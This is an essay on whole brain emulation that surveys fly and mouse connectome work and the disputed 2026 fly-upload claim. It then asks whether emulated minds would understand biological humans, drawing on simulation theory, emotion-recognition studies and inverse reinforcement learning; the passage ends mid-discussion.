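# Whole brain emulations and biological humans: mutual understanding and social position

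## What a brain emulation is and what it means to understand someone

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain turns inputs and memories into thought and action. An emulation of a retired schoolteacher would remember her pupils, dislike the music she dislikes and answer questions roughly as she would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the attempts on worms, fish and flies all fall short of the definition. The economist Robin Hanson calls emulated minds "ems". People whose minds run on living brains are called biological humans.

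"Emulation" is a stricter word than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, defines an emulation as a model that aims to match a brain's "biological components and internal, causal dynamics" at some chosen level of detail (executive summary, reprinted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*). A simulation only has to match the behaviour. Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, classes large language models as simulations in his introductory *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, because a model trained on everything a person has written will imitate her very well, but nothing inside it will resemble her brain. The difference matters most in new situations, where there is much more reason to trust a program that copies the causes of someone's behaviour than one that copies only the behaviour.

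### How to make one

Most plans follow the same sequence. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a 2013 paper by Eth and colleagues that lists four technologies: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. Turning the scan into a model involves two tasks, and the harder one tends to get less attention.

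Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians stain it with heavy metals, set it in resin and photograph it layer by layer with electron microscopes. For *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), Berg, Beckett and colleagues ran seven such microscopes for 13 months to image the nervous system of one male fruit fly. They imaged a volume of 0.082 cubic millimetres in cubes 8 nanometres on a side.

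Next, software maps the wiring by tracing each nerve cell through the stack of images. People then correct its mistakes, where it has fused two cells into one or lost a branch halfway. This correction took an estimated 44 person-years for the male fly. The result is a connectome, a list of which neurons connect to which and at how many contact points (synapses). Another program predicts from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

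But a connectome only records the brain's wiring at one moment. To simulate activity, modellers have to add rules for how cells and synapses behave, and the scan supplies few of them. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the missing information includes the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers borrow these values from other experiments, guess them, or adjust them until the model works. To learn anything after the scan, a human emulation would also need rules for how connections change with experience.

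Then a computer calculates the state of every neuron, step by step, and passes the results to a body, either a robot or a figure in a virtual world. The body moves, its senses send new input back to the computer, and the loop repeats.

If all this succeeded for a person, the running emulation would be, at any instant, a very long list of numbers. Whoever controlled the computer could save the list to a disk, or pause the calculation and resume it a year later without the emulation remembering a gap. They could also start the same list on a second machine, creating two minds with one past that would begin to differ as soon as different things happened to them. They could change the speed of the calculation too, and with it subjective time, meaning time as the emulation lives it. At a thousand times the speed of life, a subjective year would take about nine hours. The largest attempt so far,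 discussed below, ran 120 times slower than life, and at that speed a subjective day would take four months.

### Flies, mice and the state of the work in late 2026

The field has got furthest with the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, made by FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories and volunteers. The map contains 139,255 neurons from one female and 54.5 million synapses between them.

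On the same day Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, showed what the map could do with almost nothing added. They gave every neuron the same properties. Write *v* for a neuron's voltage and *g* for the input reaching it:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

The first line makes the voltage follow the input while leaking back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts, over a time *T* of about 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input fade over a time *τ* of 5 milliseconds. Whenever a neighbour fires, *g* jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse the neighbour makes onto the neuron, upwards if the neighbour is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The team tuned only the 0.275 and took every other number from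 the map or from earlier work.

They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. In every run with the real wiring, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, activity reached that neuron in one run out of 100, so the response depended on the real wiring. Of the 164 predictions that the team could check against live flies, 91% were correct.

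That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because many of the checks came from a screen of 106 cell types that tested whether activating each type would make the fly extend its mouthparts. Only 14 types did, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model scored 95%. Shiu and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 84% without the screen. Eon Systems, the company discussed below, has advertised 95% accuracy for the model's prediction of motor behaviour, in an announcement reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. That number may come from the screen. Whatever its source, it covers only feeding and cleaning the antennae, and flies have many other behaviours.

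We learn more from the model's errors than from its score. In the model, no neuron is active until something stimulates it, but a living brain is always active, and some neurons work by silencing others that would otherwise fire. This is probably why the model got a cell type called Phantom wrong. It also missed one called Usnea, which seems to act through slow chemical signals called neuropeptides. The model leaves these out, along with hunger and every other internal state.

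The fly models are also models of a species, while a human emulation has to get one person's history right. Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that one fly's map is useful for studying any normal fly because the strong connections are largely the same from animal to animal. An exception they note is the main neurons of the mushroom body, which a fly needs for learning and remembering smells. These neurons vary a lot between flies, so the parts that the models can most safely treat as standard are those that carry the least personal history. Mineault adds that learning accounts for much more of what the mammalian cortex does than of what a fly's brain does.

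#### The claim of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Philip Shiu heads engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method a few days later. The team had connected the 2024 brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, the model runs, and the software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One sets forward speed, two steer, and others trigger grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a real fly's walk, then move the legs.

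Specialists object to that last step. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a "go forward" command into coordinated steps, and that Eon's fly has none of them. Walking is already built into the simulated body. A three-line script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a working example of the same problem from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington. The group attached the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the creature walked.

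Eon concedes nearly all of this in its own post. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, the visual activity shown in the video has little effect on what the fly does, and learning is largely absent. Shiu told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". The remaining dispute is over what counts as an upload. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, maintains that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that by this standard the 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model with some anatomy in it, and the critics have the stronger argument here. No peer-reviewed account of the combined system had appeared by the middle of October 2026, according to *Муха на экране*, a review of the affair in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант.

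How much detail an emulation needs is a separate, open question. In the discussion beneath the essay, one reader argued that artificial neural networks survive heavy pruning and added noise, so brains, which evolved in noisier conditions, should tolerate a rough copy. Another replied that this holds only for independent errors, whereas an error that is the same in every neuron does not average out. They cited LSD, a minute dose of which shows that a small, uniform change in signalling can have large effects. The second reader seems to be right about the kind of error at issue, because if giving every neuron the same parameters is an error, it affects all of them in the same way.

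The nerve cord missing from earlier maps has now been mapped together with the brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in its final version in *Cell* on 3 September, covers both in the male fly. The map has 166,691 neurons by the preprint's count, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It is still incomplete, since only about 40% of the connections detected in the preprint had a fully checked neuron at both ends. Within days of publication, hobbyists had the virtual male playing video games, which caused general amusement and some unease. Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of these demonstrations do not run from sensation through to movement. The fly that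 played a rhythm game had trained on one track and could not play the others.

#### From flies to mice

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping them would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for the imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million. The lower estimate relies on three advances: a gel that swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that does most of the checking.

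These forecasts assume a steep fall in cost. Schons puts the present cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron, or over $70 billion for the whole brain. Mapping it for $100 million would require a cost of about $1.40 per neuron.

A map is not enough to emulate a brain. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which is also an appeal to funders, estimates that an attempt to emulate a mouse would cost at least about $1 billion. It names experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of computing power. To find out how neurons behave, researchers have to record them in a living animal, and so far they can record only about 2% of a mouse's neurons at single-cell resolution. Schons thinks recording all of them may not be possible until late this century, "if at all". The summary estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons (flies, bees, small fish)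 could arrive within the decade. Eon's plan in March to emulate a mouse within two years, reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, is hard to reconcile with any of these numbers.

The one full-scale attempt for humans came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers had no wiring diagram, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show a single cell. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a real human emulation "likely a few decades away".

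### A patient who will not eat

So nobody can yet ask an emulation whether it understands anyone, and any argument that it does or doesn't has to be indirect. Anyone making such an argument also has to specify what they mean by "understanding a person", because the phrase covers several different achievements. An ordinary example shows how they differ.

Four days after bowel surgery, a man in hospital sends back his lunch untouched, as he did his breakfast.

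The nurse looking after him may know that he will send back his supper as well. This is prediction, which means knowing what someone will do without claiming to know why. She could predict it from his chart, and so could a program trained on ten thousand charts.

She may also think that he wants to go home, that he believes food will bring the vomiting back, and that he is making a mistake, since the surgeons will not discharge him until he eats. This is attribution, which means saying what someone wants and believes, and where they err. It differs from even a detailed prediction, because two people can predict the same behavior while attributing different wishes and beliefs. Suppose the man has quietly decided to die, and refuses the same three meals. A nurse who thinks he has that wish will see his refusal as a choice, while her colleague sees it as a mistake. Both will correctly predict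 that he refuses supper, but they should respond differently. A nurse could test her guess by offering him something for the nausea and watching what he does. Whether enough such tests would always settle the matter is one of the main points in dispute.

The nurse may also understand what the experience is like for him, including the smell of gravy coming down the corridor and the dread of the first mouthful. This is cognitive empathy. She may manage it by remembering how sick she was in her own pregnancy and adjusting for the differences. This method is called mental simulation because she uses her own mind as a model of his, and it is unrelated to computer simulation. If her own stomach tightens as she lifts the lid off the plate, that is affective empathy, which means being moved by another person's state. People often call both "empathy", but one can occur without the other. After twenty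 years on the ward, she may understand his dread without feeling it, or she may feel a fear that she mistakes for his.

Sympathy is concern for someone's good, and it doesn't require understanding them accurately. A patient's brother who brings him soup and insists that he eat it can be very sympathetic without understanding what the patient is going through. Understanding doesn't require sympathy either. A swindler has to know what his victim hopes for and how it feels to hope for it, but he doesn't wish the victim well.

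Either the nurse or the patient could be an emulation. If the nurse is the emulation, copied from a woman who spent her career on such wards, she remembers eating and being sick, though she may no longer do either. If the patient is the emulation, he might refuse something no biological human has ever faced, such as being paused overnight by the technicians. His biological nurse can learn to predict that refusal within a week, but she has never been paused, so she has no memory of it to draw on. One of the two could therefore understand the other without being understood in return.

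There are four main views on the first direction, whether emulations would understand biological humans. Some people think they would, because they were once human themselves and would still have human memories and a human mind to model others with. Others think understanding someone only takes watching how they behave in enough different conditions, so a shared past would at most make it easier. A third group expects emulations to start out close to biological humans and then grow apart from them, as copying, speed and the loss of a living body changed what they knew and cared about. A fourth group denies that an emulation would have any experience, in which case it might predict the man on the ward perfectly at every meal but lack the experience needed to understand him.

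## The view that emulations would understand humans because they were human

If technicians accurately copied the ward nurse's brain and started the emulation the next morning, it would know everything about patients that she knew. It would remember her pregnancy sickness and the families she had sat with. It would also have whatever skill she used to tell a frightened patient from a stubborn one, even if nobody, including her, could explain that skill. The great strength of this view is that nobody has to work out how people understand each other in order to copy the ability, just as a photocopier can copy a letter in a language its owner can't read.

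Robin Hanson makes a similar assumption in *The Age of Em* (2016). He says an em has "the same mental habits and styles" as the person it came from, and he expects ems to keep falling in love and forming couples. He assumes faithful emulation and works out the consequences, so his book can't be evidence that emulations would be faithful.

Copying the ability to understand humans doesn't guarantee that it will keep working in new circumstances, such as life without a stomach. To judge whether it will, we need some idea of how it works. Simulation theory is the account that best supports this view, though it also exposes the view's main weakness.

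### Using one's own mind as the model

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its best-known defender. The theory holds that people understand each other by using their own minds as models. Gordon, Heal and Goldman were arguing against "theory-theory", which holds that people apply a mostly unconscious theory of how minds work. One rule in such a theory might be that someone who wants a newspaper, and believes the corner shop sells it, will usually go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares the two approaches to ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, as in theory-theory, or build a model and test it, as in simulation theory.

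Suppose the nurse wants to know whether the man who refused lunch will eat supper. She first imagines being in his situation and believing that food will bring the vomiting back. She then uses her own decision-making process to decide what to do given that pretend belief. The process runs "offline", meaning that she decides to refuse the imagined meal but doesn't push away her own sandwich. Finally, she attributes that decision to him and predicts that he will refuse supper because he is afraid of it.

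Someone who predicts another person's behaviour by simulating his mind has to keep her own beliefs out of the simulation. If he thinks some food is unsafe and she knows it is safe, she will wrongly expect him to eat it if she lets her own knowledge in. Simulation theorists call keeping such beliefs out "quarantine", and people are often bad at it. For example, they tend to assume that others know what they know. Goldman and Gordon count these egocentric errors as evidence for their theory, because people who use their own minds as the model would be likely to make them. An emulation would inherit this tendency, and the more its life differed from a human's, the more of its own beliefs it would have to keep out.

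Goldman and Gordon disagree about the last step. Goldman thinks the nurse notices the pretend state in herself, recognises it as fear and then judges that the patient has it too. Gordon thinks she doesn't need to examine her own state. Once she has taken up the patient's point of view, she only has to look at the tray and find it threatening.

Gordon (2025) goes further in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, proposing that the brain starts with one set of facts for everybody, without marking them as mine or yours, and changes it only when someone's behaviour doesn't fit. If a man staring at his phone walks straight into a puddle, an observer deletes the puddle from the facts the man is acting on. Gordon likens this to video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the previous one and the system looks only for differences. The method takes little effort among people who live in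 the same place and care about the same things, but he says it needs many more corrections for people from distant cultures.

If Gordon is right, an emulation needs to share a world with humans, as well as a type of mind, to understand them. An emulation that works on the ward through a robot can see the same puddle as everyone else. But Hanson expects most emulations to work and relax in virtual reality, where a puddle exists only if someone has created it. Such an emulation would have to deliberately remember wet floors, stairs and cold food when imagining a human's day.

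Daniel Dennett objected early on that simulating another person is really a way of using a theory about them. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what she imagines happening depends on what she knows about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that another person, unlike a bridge, works much as she does, so she can use her own mind's response as a guide to theirs. Their reply applies to an emulation that imagines being betrayed by a friend, but less clearly to one that imagines going a day without food, which may be closer to imagining the bridge.

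Frank Jackson then asked whether the simulator must at least believe that other people are like her, which would already be a small theory. One answer is that the likeness only has to exist, and she doesn't have to believe in it. This is a good answer, but it implies that an emulation that simulates humans without checking whether it is still like them will go on giving confident answers about them after it has stopped being like them.

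### Minds of the same build

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, uses television aliens to make a similar argument in *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He says a human brain is far too complicated to predict by studying its parts. People can still predict each other because their brains have nearly the same design, so one person can set their own brain to believe what the other believes. He calls this "empathic inference". It takes little effort, but Fabiano's *Empathic Inference* notes that it doesn't reveal the mechanisms behind the reactions it predicts.

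In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (June 2008), Yudkowsky argues from genetics that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal among humans. Such machinery needs many genes working together. If it needed six genes, and each was present in a tenth of the population, only one person in a million would have all six, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. He concludes that most of the variation between people must be in smaller adjustments. One reader replied that these adjustments can matter a great deal, since everyone may have the machinery for pity while some people feel a lot of it and others almost none. That seems right, but such differences limit how well biological humans understand each other as much as they would limit an emulation's understanding of humans.

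Empathic inference misleads when the other mind is built differently. People can't feel an emotion that humans don't have, just as they can't rearrange their visual cortex to see in four dimensions. Yudkowsky worries that people apply empathic inference to aliens and AI anyway, because the only complex minds their ancestors had to model were human. He doesn't discuss emulations in these essays, but by his standard a faithful emulation counts as a human mind for this purpose, because it has the same design in a different material.

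In *Sympathetic Minds*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky distinguishes empathy, his word for this kind of inference, from "sympathy", by which he means smiling when someone else smiles and wincing when they wince. Sympathy in this sense is closer to affective empathy than to concern for someone's good. He suspects, but isn't sure, that it is on by default in humans. If he is right, it would be on in a new emulation too.

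The same essay describes a mind that could do without either. A program could build a separate model of a person and study it without taking on any of the person's states. An emulation is also a program, but it would not come with an understanding of its own code. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise one beyond a limited set of tweaks. At first, then, an emulation would probably have to understand people the way humans do.

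### The argument in premises

The argument can now be stated in full:

1. People understand each other mainly by using their own minds as models.
2. A faithful emulation has the same mental machinery as the person it came from.
3. It keeps that person's memories of human life, which tell it how to set up the model.
4. It has a body, or a substitute that supplies the signals a body would.
5. So it understands biological humans about as well as that person did.

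Theory-theorists reject the premise that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. Many researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes. The dispute may not matter much for this argument, because if the nurse understands patients through an unconscious theory, that theory is stored in her brain and the emulation gets a copy. A theory might even survive the loss of a body better than simulation would, since one can know that hungry people are irritable without being hungry.

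Theory-theory is a bigger challenge to the idea that having been human gives an emulation an understanding of people that no outsider could acquire. If understanding people requires only the right information, a mind that was never human could in principle learn that information.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols attack simulation theory more directly, calling it very implausible in an article reprinted as *Folk Psychology* (2011). One of their examples is an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When a researcher later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Stich and Nichols argue that people who hear about the experiment don't expect this gap, though they should if they predict the buyers' behavior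 by running their own decision process.

Simulation theorists can reply that hearing about a ticket is different from holding one, so the simulation receives the wrong input. I find that plausible as psychology, but it is awkward for anyone who uses the theory to argue that emulations would understand humans. If a description can't substitute for holding a one-dollar ticket, it is unlikely to substitute for being hungry.

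#### Fidelity

No one can test the fidelity of a human emulation yet, but the fly models suggest what an early one might lack. The model that predicted feeding accurately did not include hunger or neuropeptides. A human emulation with similar gaps might remember its children's names and hold a good conversation, yet have blunted moods. If it used its own mind to model someone else's, that model would have the same gaps.

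The definition of simulation also poses a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a working definition on which one mental state simulates another only if it resembles the other and comes from reusing the same type of mechanism, where a mechanism is a physical structure such as part of the brain. An emulation runs on computer chips, so on a strict reading it couldn't mentally simulate a biological human at all. Heal raised a related difficulty in 1994. She imagined a mind with two decision-making mechanisms, one for real decisions and one for imagined ones, that followed the same logical principles. If the imagined decisions still count as simulations, as she thinks, then the definition shouldn't mention mechanisms. Her approach seems better here, because whether the emulated nurse is right about supper depends on whether her decision process gives the same answer as the patient's,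 whatever hardware it runs on.

#### Memory

The emulation's memories would be as good as the original's on the day of the scan. They would also begin to go out of date, as anyone's do. Yudkowsky mentions watching *Psycho*, a film from 1960, and finding its buttoned-up Americans more alien than most of the aliens on television. An emulation that relied on memories of that age would misjudge what embarrasses people now. (Whether emulations would drift away from humans in other ways is the subject of a separate view.)

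A more immediate problem is that people remember the facts about a feeling better than the feeling itself. A woman may remember that she was hungry after a long walk and cried because a café was shut, but it is much harder for her to recall how the hunger felt. Such memories may therefore be of limited use for understanding humans if an emulation has no body.

### What a missing body would take away

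Hanson writes that ems "need not suffer" hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. This leaves open whether they would, and the answer could differ for each of these. Hunger depends heavily on signals from the gut and the blood, so an emulation without those inputs might never be hungry unless a programmer supplied them. Tiredness builds up partly in the brain, so a faithful emulation might get tired even without a body, until someone edited the tiredness out.

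On Heal's own version of simulation theory, the lack of such states seems less serious. She thinks simulation works only where one thought leads to another for a reason. If a man wants sushi and believes he can order it by phone, someone else can predict what he will do by imagining having the same desire and belief. Simulation doesn't work for something that merely acts on the mind, such as a drug, because predicting its effects requires information about them. Taking the drug oneself might provide some of that information, but it wouldn't be mental simulation. Hunger and exhaustion act on the mind in much the same way, so on Heal's account a well-fed human can't mentally simulate a starving one either, and the emulation is at no greater disadvantage.

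#### People who lost an emotion

The best evidence that an emulation would be worse at understanding humans comes from patients who lost the capacity to feel a particular emotion and also became bad at recognising it in others.

One of them, known as S.M., has a rare genetic disease that destroyed both of her amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that are involved in fear. In 1994 the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and his colleagues showed her photographs of faces and asked her to rate how strongly each expressed six emotions. She saw much less fear in the frightened faces than other people did, although she had no trouble recognising familiar people. Researchers later took her to a pet shop full of snakes and to a haunted house, and she seemed curious rather than afraid.

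Another patient, N.K., had damage to the left insula, a region involved in disgust, and to some neighbouring areas. Andrew Calder and his colleagues reported in 2000 that he was poor at recognising disgust in faces and in sounds such as retching. He also reported less disgust than other people on questionnaires, but his scores for fear and anger were normal.

Brain scans of healthy people fit this pattern. Bruno Wicker and his colleagues (2003) showed volunteers films of disgusted faces and then had them inhale foul smells. Part of the left insula responded to both. The evidence for anger is weaker. Volunteers who took a drug that blocks dopamine became worse at recognising angry faces in particular, but the evidence that dopamine is involved in producing anger comes largely from studies of aggression in animals.

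Goldman and Chandra Sripada argued in 2005 that simulation best explains these paired deficits. On their account, people recognise an emotion in a face by producing a version of it in themselves, so someone who can't produce the emotion can't recognise it. If they are right, an emulation that never feels nausea should have trouble seeing that a patient is about to be sick, however much it knows about nausea.

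The most serious difficulty for this explanation involves S.M. herself. In 2005 Adolphs and his colleagues found that she hardly looked at people's eyes, which carry much of the information about fear. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fearful faces as well as anyone, even though her amygdalae were still damaged. Her trouble with fearful faces therefore seems to have come from where she was looking, and a lack of fear can't have been enough to cause it. The improvement didn't last, because she stopped looking at the eyes when she was no longer told to.

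The evidence on disgust is more mixed. People with Huntington's disease, which progressively damages the brain, tend to feel less disgust and to miss it in other people's faces, even though they can see the faces well and know what disgust is. They can still recognise disgust from visual clues other than the face. Barlassina, in *Simulation is not enough*, concludes that recognising disgust by sight takes both simulation and theory. Yousefi Heris reviews the evidence on fear, disgust and anger and argues that people don't recognise emotions by simulation at all.

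A more basic reason not to apply these studies directly to emulations is that S.M. and N.K. lost brain tissue, whereas an emulation would still have its amygdalae and insula in emulated form but lack the body that sends them signals. People with an intact brain and an unresponsive body are a better, though imperfect, comparison. Moebius syndrome, for example, paralyses the face from birth, so people who have it can't copy anyone's expression. They have done as well as others at naming emotions in faces when they could choose from a list of words, and very badly when they had no list. Copying a face therefore can't be essential for recognising its expression, but it may help when there are few other cues. In pure autonomic failure, the body largely stops making automatic adjustments such as changes in heart rate. Heims and colleagues reported in 2004 that social and motivational functioning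 did not critically depend on feedback from those responses.

None of these people lack hunger or nausea, so the comparison is limited. I think an emulation without those states would usually recognise them in others from the situation, but would be less reliable when it had only a face to judge by.

A substitute body could narrow the gap, but it would need internal signals as well as arms and eyes. In 2013 researchers asked S.M. and two other people with the same kind of brain damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which creates a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, including S.M., who had not been afraid of snakes or haunted houses. A virtual body without breath, blood chemistry or a gut would lack this kind of signal.

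### Bad news at four in the morning

Suppose an emulation copied from a hospital consultant handles calls to families at night. At four in the morning he has to tell a woman that the hospital has postponed her father's operation for the second time. He has to judge how she will take the news when she has been awake for 22 hours and hasn't eaten since lunch.

He first imagines that the patient is his own father and that the hospital had promised Thursday. This makes him angry, and then he urgently wants to know the new date. This is a chain of reasons, so he can simulate it even on Heal's restrictive account. He then makes sure he has a date to give her.

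The emulation is comfortable himself, so he has so far imagined the woman as rested and well fed. He expects her to argue sharply but to follow an explanation about intensive-care beds. A biological consultant who had just slept and eaten could easily make the same mistake. The emulation needs information to correct it. He remembers crying over a parking ticket after a night shift as a junior doctor, and he knows that exhausted relatives often take in the first sentence and little else. He can't tell how bad a state this woman is in, and she might go quiet, shout, or hear "postponed" as "he's dying". He decides to begin with one short sentence and explain later.

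Unlike a biological doctor, he could also ask the technicians to start a copy of him and feed it the signals of a body that has gone 22 hours without sleep and many hours without food, then ask the copy how the news sounds. Heal would say that this is like taking the drug oneself, and so isn't mental simulation. It might still be more informative than imagining. But if emulations have feelings, it would mean making a mind miserable to plan a phone call. The result would also depend on whether the artificial signals were right, and he could check them only against memories of a body he no longer has.

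The philosopher Shaun Gallagher would disagree with the starting assumption of this analysis. According to his interaction theory, people in everyday encounters seldom work out each other's minds as detached observers. They see anger or grief in a face or hear it in a voice and respond, and the other person responds in turn. He also doubts that simulation could be reliable when people differ so much, because it may only tell someone how they would feel in the other person's situation. Simulation theorists reply that people perceive and reason in very similar ways, and that people do make the mistakes Gallagher describes.

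Gallagher has a point about the phone call, though. The consultant says that the operation won't be on Thursday, then hears only breathing for four seconds. He drops the rest of his plan and asks whether anyone is with her and when she last ate. His prediction only had to be good enough to start the conversation, because he can correct it from her reactions as long as he runs at her speed and hears her clearly. For this call, an emulation with no appetite and a good connection might do better than one with a perfect artificial stomach and a two-second delay.

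## The view that watching behaviour in enough conditions is sufficient

The consultant planned his phone call from memory but corrected the plan by listening. Some people would say that the listening was what mattered, and that an observer with no human past could learn everything it needed by watching how people behave in enough different conditions.

The case for this view is strong. Suppose an observer knows what a woman would do in every condition she could ever meet, including what she would say if her sister asked whether she was happy, how long she would pause first, and whether she would tell a stranger the same thing. Now suppose a second woman would act identically in all those conditions. It is hard to name anything useful left to learn about how the two differ. If there is nothing, then a complete account of behaviour is a complete understanding, and anyone able to compile that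 account could understand humans without ever having been one.

Economists already work partly this way. Using Paul Samuelson's mid-20th-century theory of "revealed preference", they infer what people want from what they choose.

By definition, an observer with the full account can predict what the woman will do, but whether he can also manage attribution is disputed. Computer scientists have studied this closely because they want machines to learn people's goals by watching them. Their evidence is nearly all mathematical. We can learn from it what a perfect observer could infer about an idealised person, but much less about how well real observers do.

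### Four terms

An environment consists of the situations someone can be in, the actions they can take in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next situation. It does not include what the person wants. For the man on the surgical ward, one situation is having a tray of food in front of him. He can eat or push the tray away, and if he eats, there is some chance he will vomit.

A policy is a full description of what he would do in every situation, including how he would respond to meals that nobody will ever bring him. It can cover what he says as well as what he eats.

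A reward function gives each situation a number for how much a person wants it. A planner turns those numbers into a policy. A perfect planner always picks the action with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less than sooner ones. Human planning is imperfect because people panic, forget and misjudge the odds.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working backwards from a policy to a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000 and noticed that many different reward functions fit the same policy.

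### What a rational person's choices reveal

If an animal in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square marked X, it obviously likes X. But it may also like a square marked Y that lies on some of those paths, and watching it in that maze, however long, can't settle the question. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses a maze like this to show how changing the walls can help. In one new maze, the animal goes to Y, so Y is worth something to it. In another, it prefers Y when Y is at most 4 steps away and X is at least 11. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a fifth, Y must then be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of what X is worth.

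The general method has the same logic. For a perfect planner, Ng and Russell proved that a policy π fits a reward function *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *P*π and *P*a contain the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy and under the action, *I* is the identity matrix, and *γ* is the discount factor for later rewards. The left side compares the rewards the person can expect after her usual choice and after *a*, and the inequality requires that her usual choice is never worse. Each environment therefore rules out some reward functions, a new environment rules out others, and the observer keeps those that remain.

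Amin and Singh then asked how much this approach could reveal if the experimenter could arrange any environment. The experimenter first finds the outcomes the person wants most and least by offering her outcomes in pairs and keeping the ones she chooses or the ones she rejects. He then offers her gambles to place every other outcome between those two.

Suppose a woman values getting nothing at 0, a piece of fruit at 1/3 and a piece of chocolate at 1. An experimenter knows only that she likes chocolate most and getting nothing least. He offers her a choice between fruit for certain and a ticket that wins chocolate with probability *q* and otherwise wins nothing. The ticket is worth *q* to her, so she takes the fruit when *q* is below 1/3 and the ticket when it is above. He has to find the value of *q* at which she switches.

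He starts at *q* = 0.5. She takes the ticket, so fruit is worth less than 0.5. At 0.25 she takes the fruit, so it is worth more than 0.25. At 0.375 she takes the ticket again. Each answer halves the range, and after seven of them he knows fruit is worth between 0.328 and 0.336, a range narrower than 0.01.

With *d* outcomes and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε. For 1,000 outcomes and an error of 0.01, it would take ten experiments to find the person's favourite outcome, ten to find the least favourite, and seven to find the values of all the rest. But in each experiment the observer sees what the person would do in every situation within one environment, so these 27 experiments could contain about 9,000 separate choices. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to imagine an experimenter with so much control.

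More limited control over the environment still helps. They also simulated an agent in a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose each new maze to expose the most likely errors in the current estimate. After three mazes, their program had found all the goals and most of the hazards, whereas an observer who stayed with the first maze would only have seen the agent walk to the nearest goal.

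#### Scale and starting point

Even unlimited experiments can't determine the scale or zero point of the woman's values, because multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of her choices. For example, values of 10, 20 and 40 fit her choices exactly as well as 0, 1/3 and 1.

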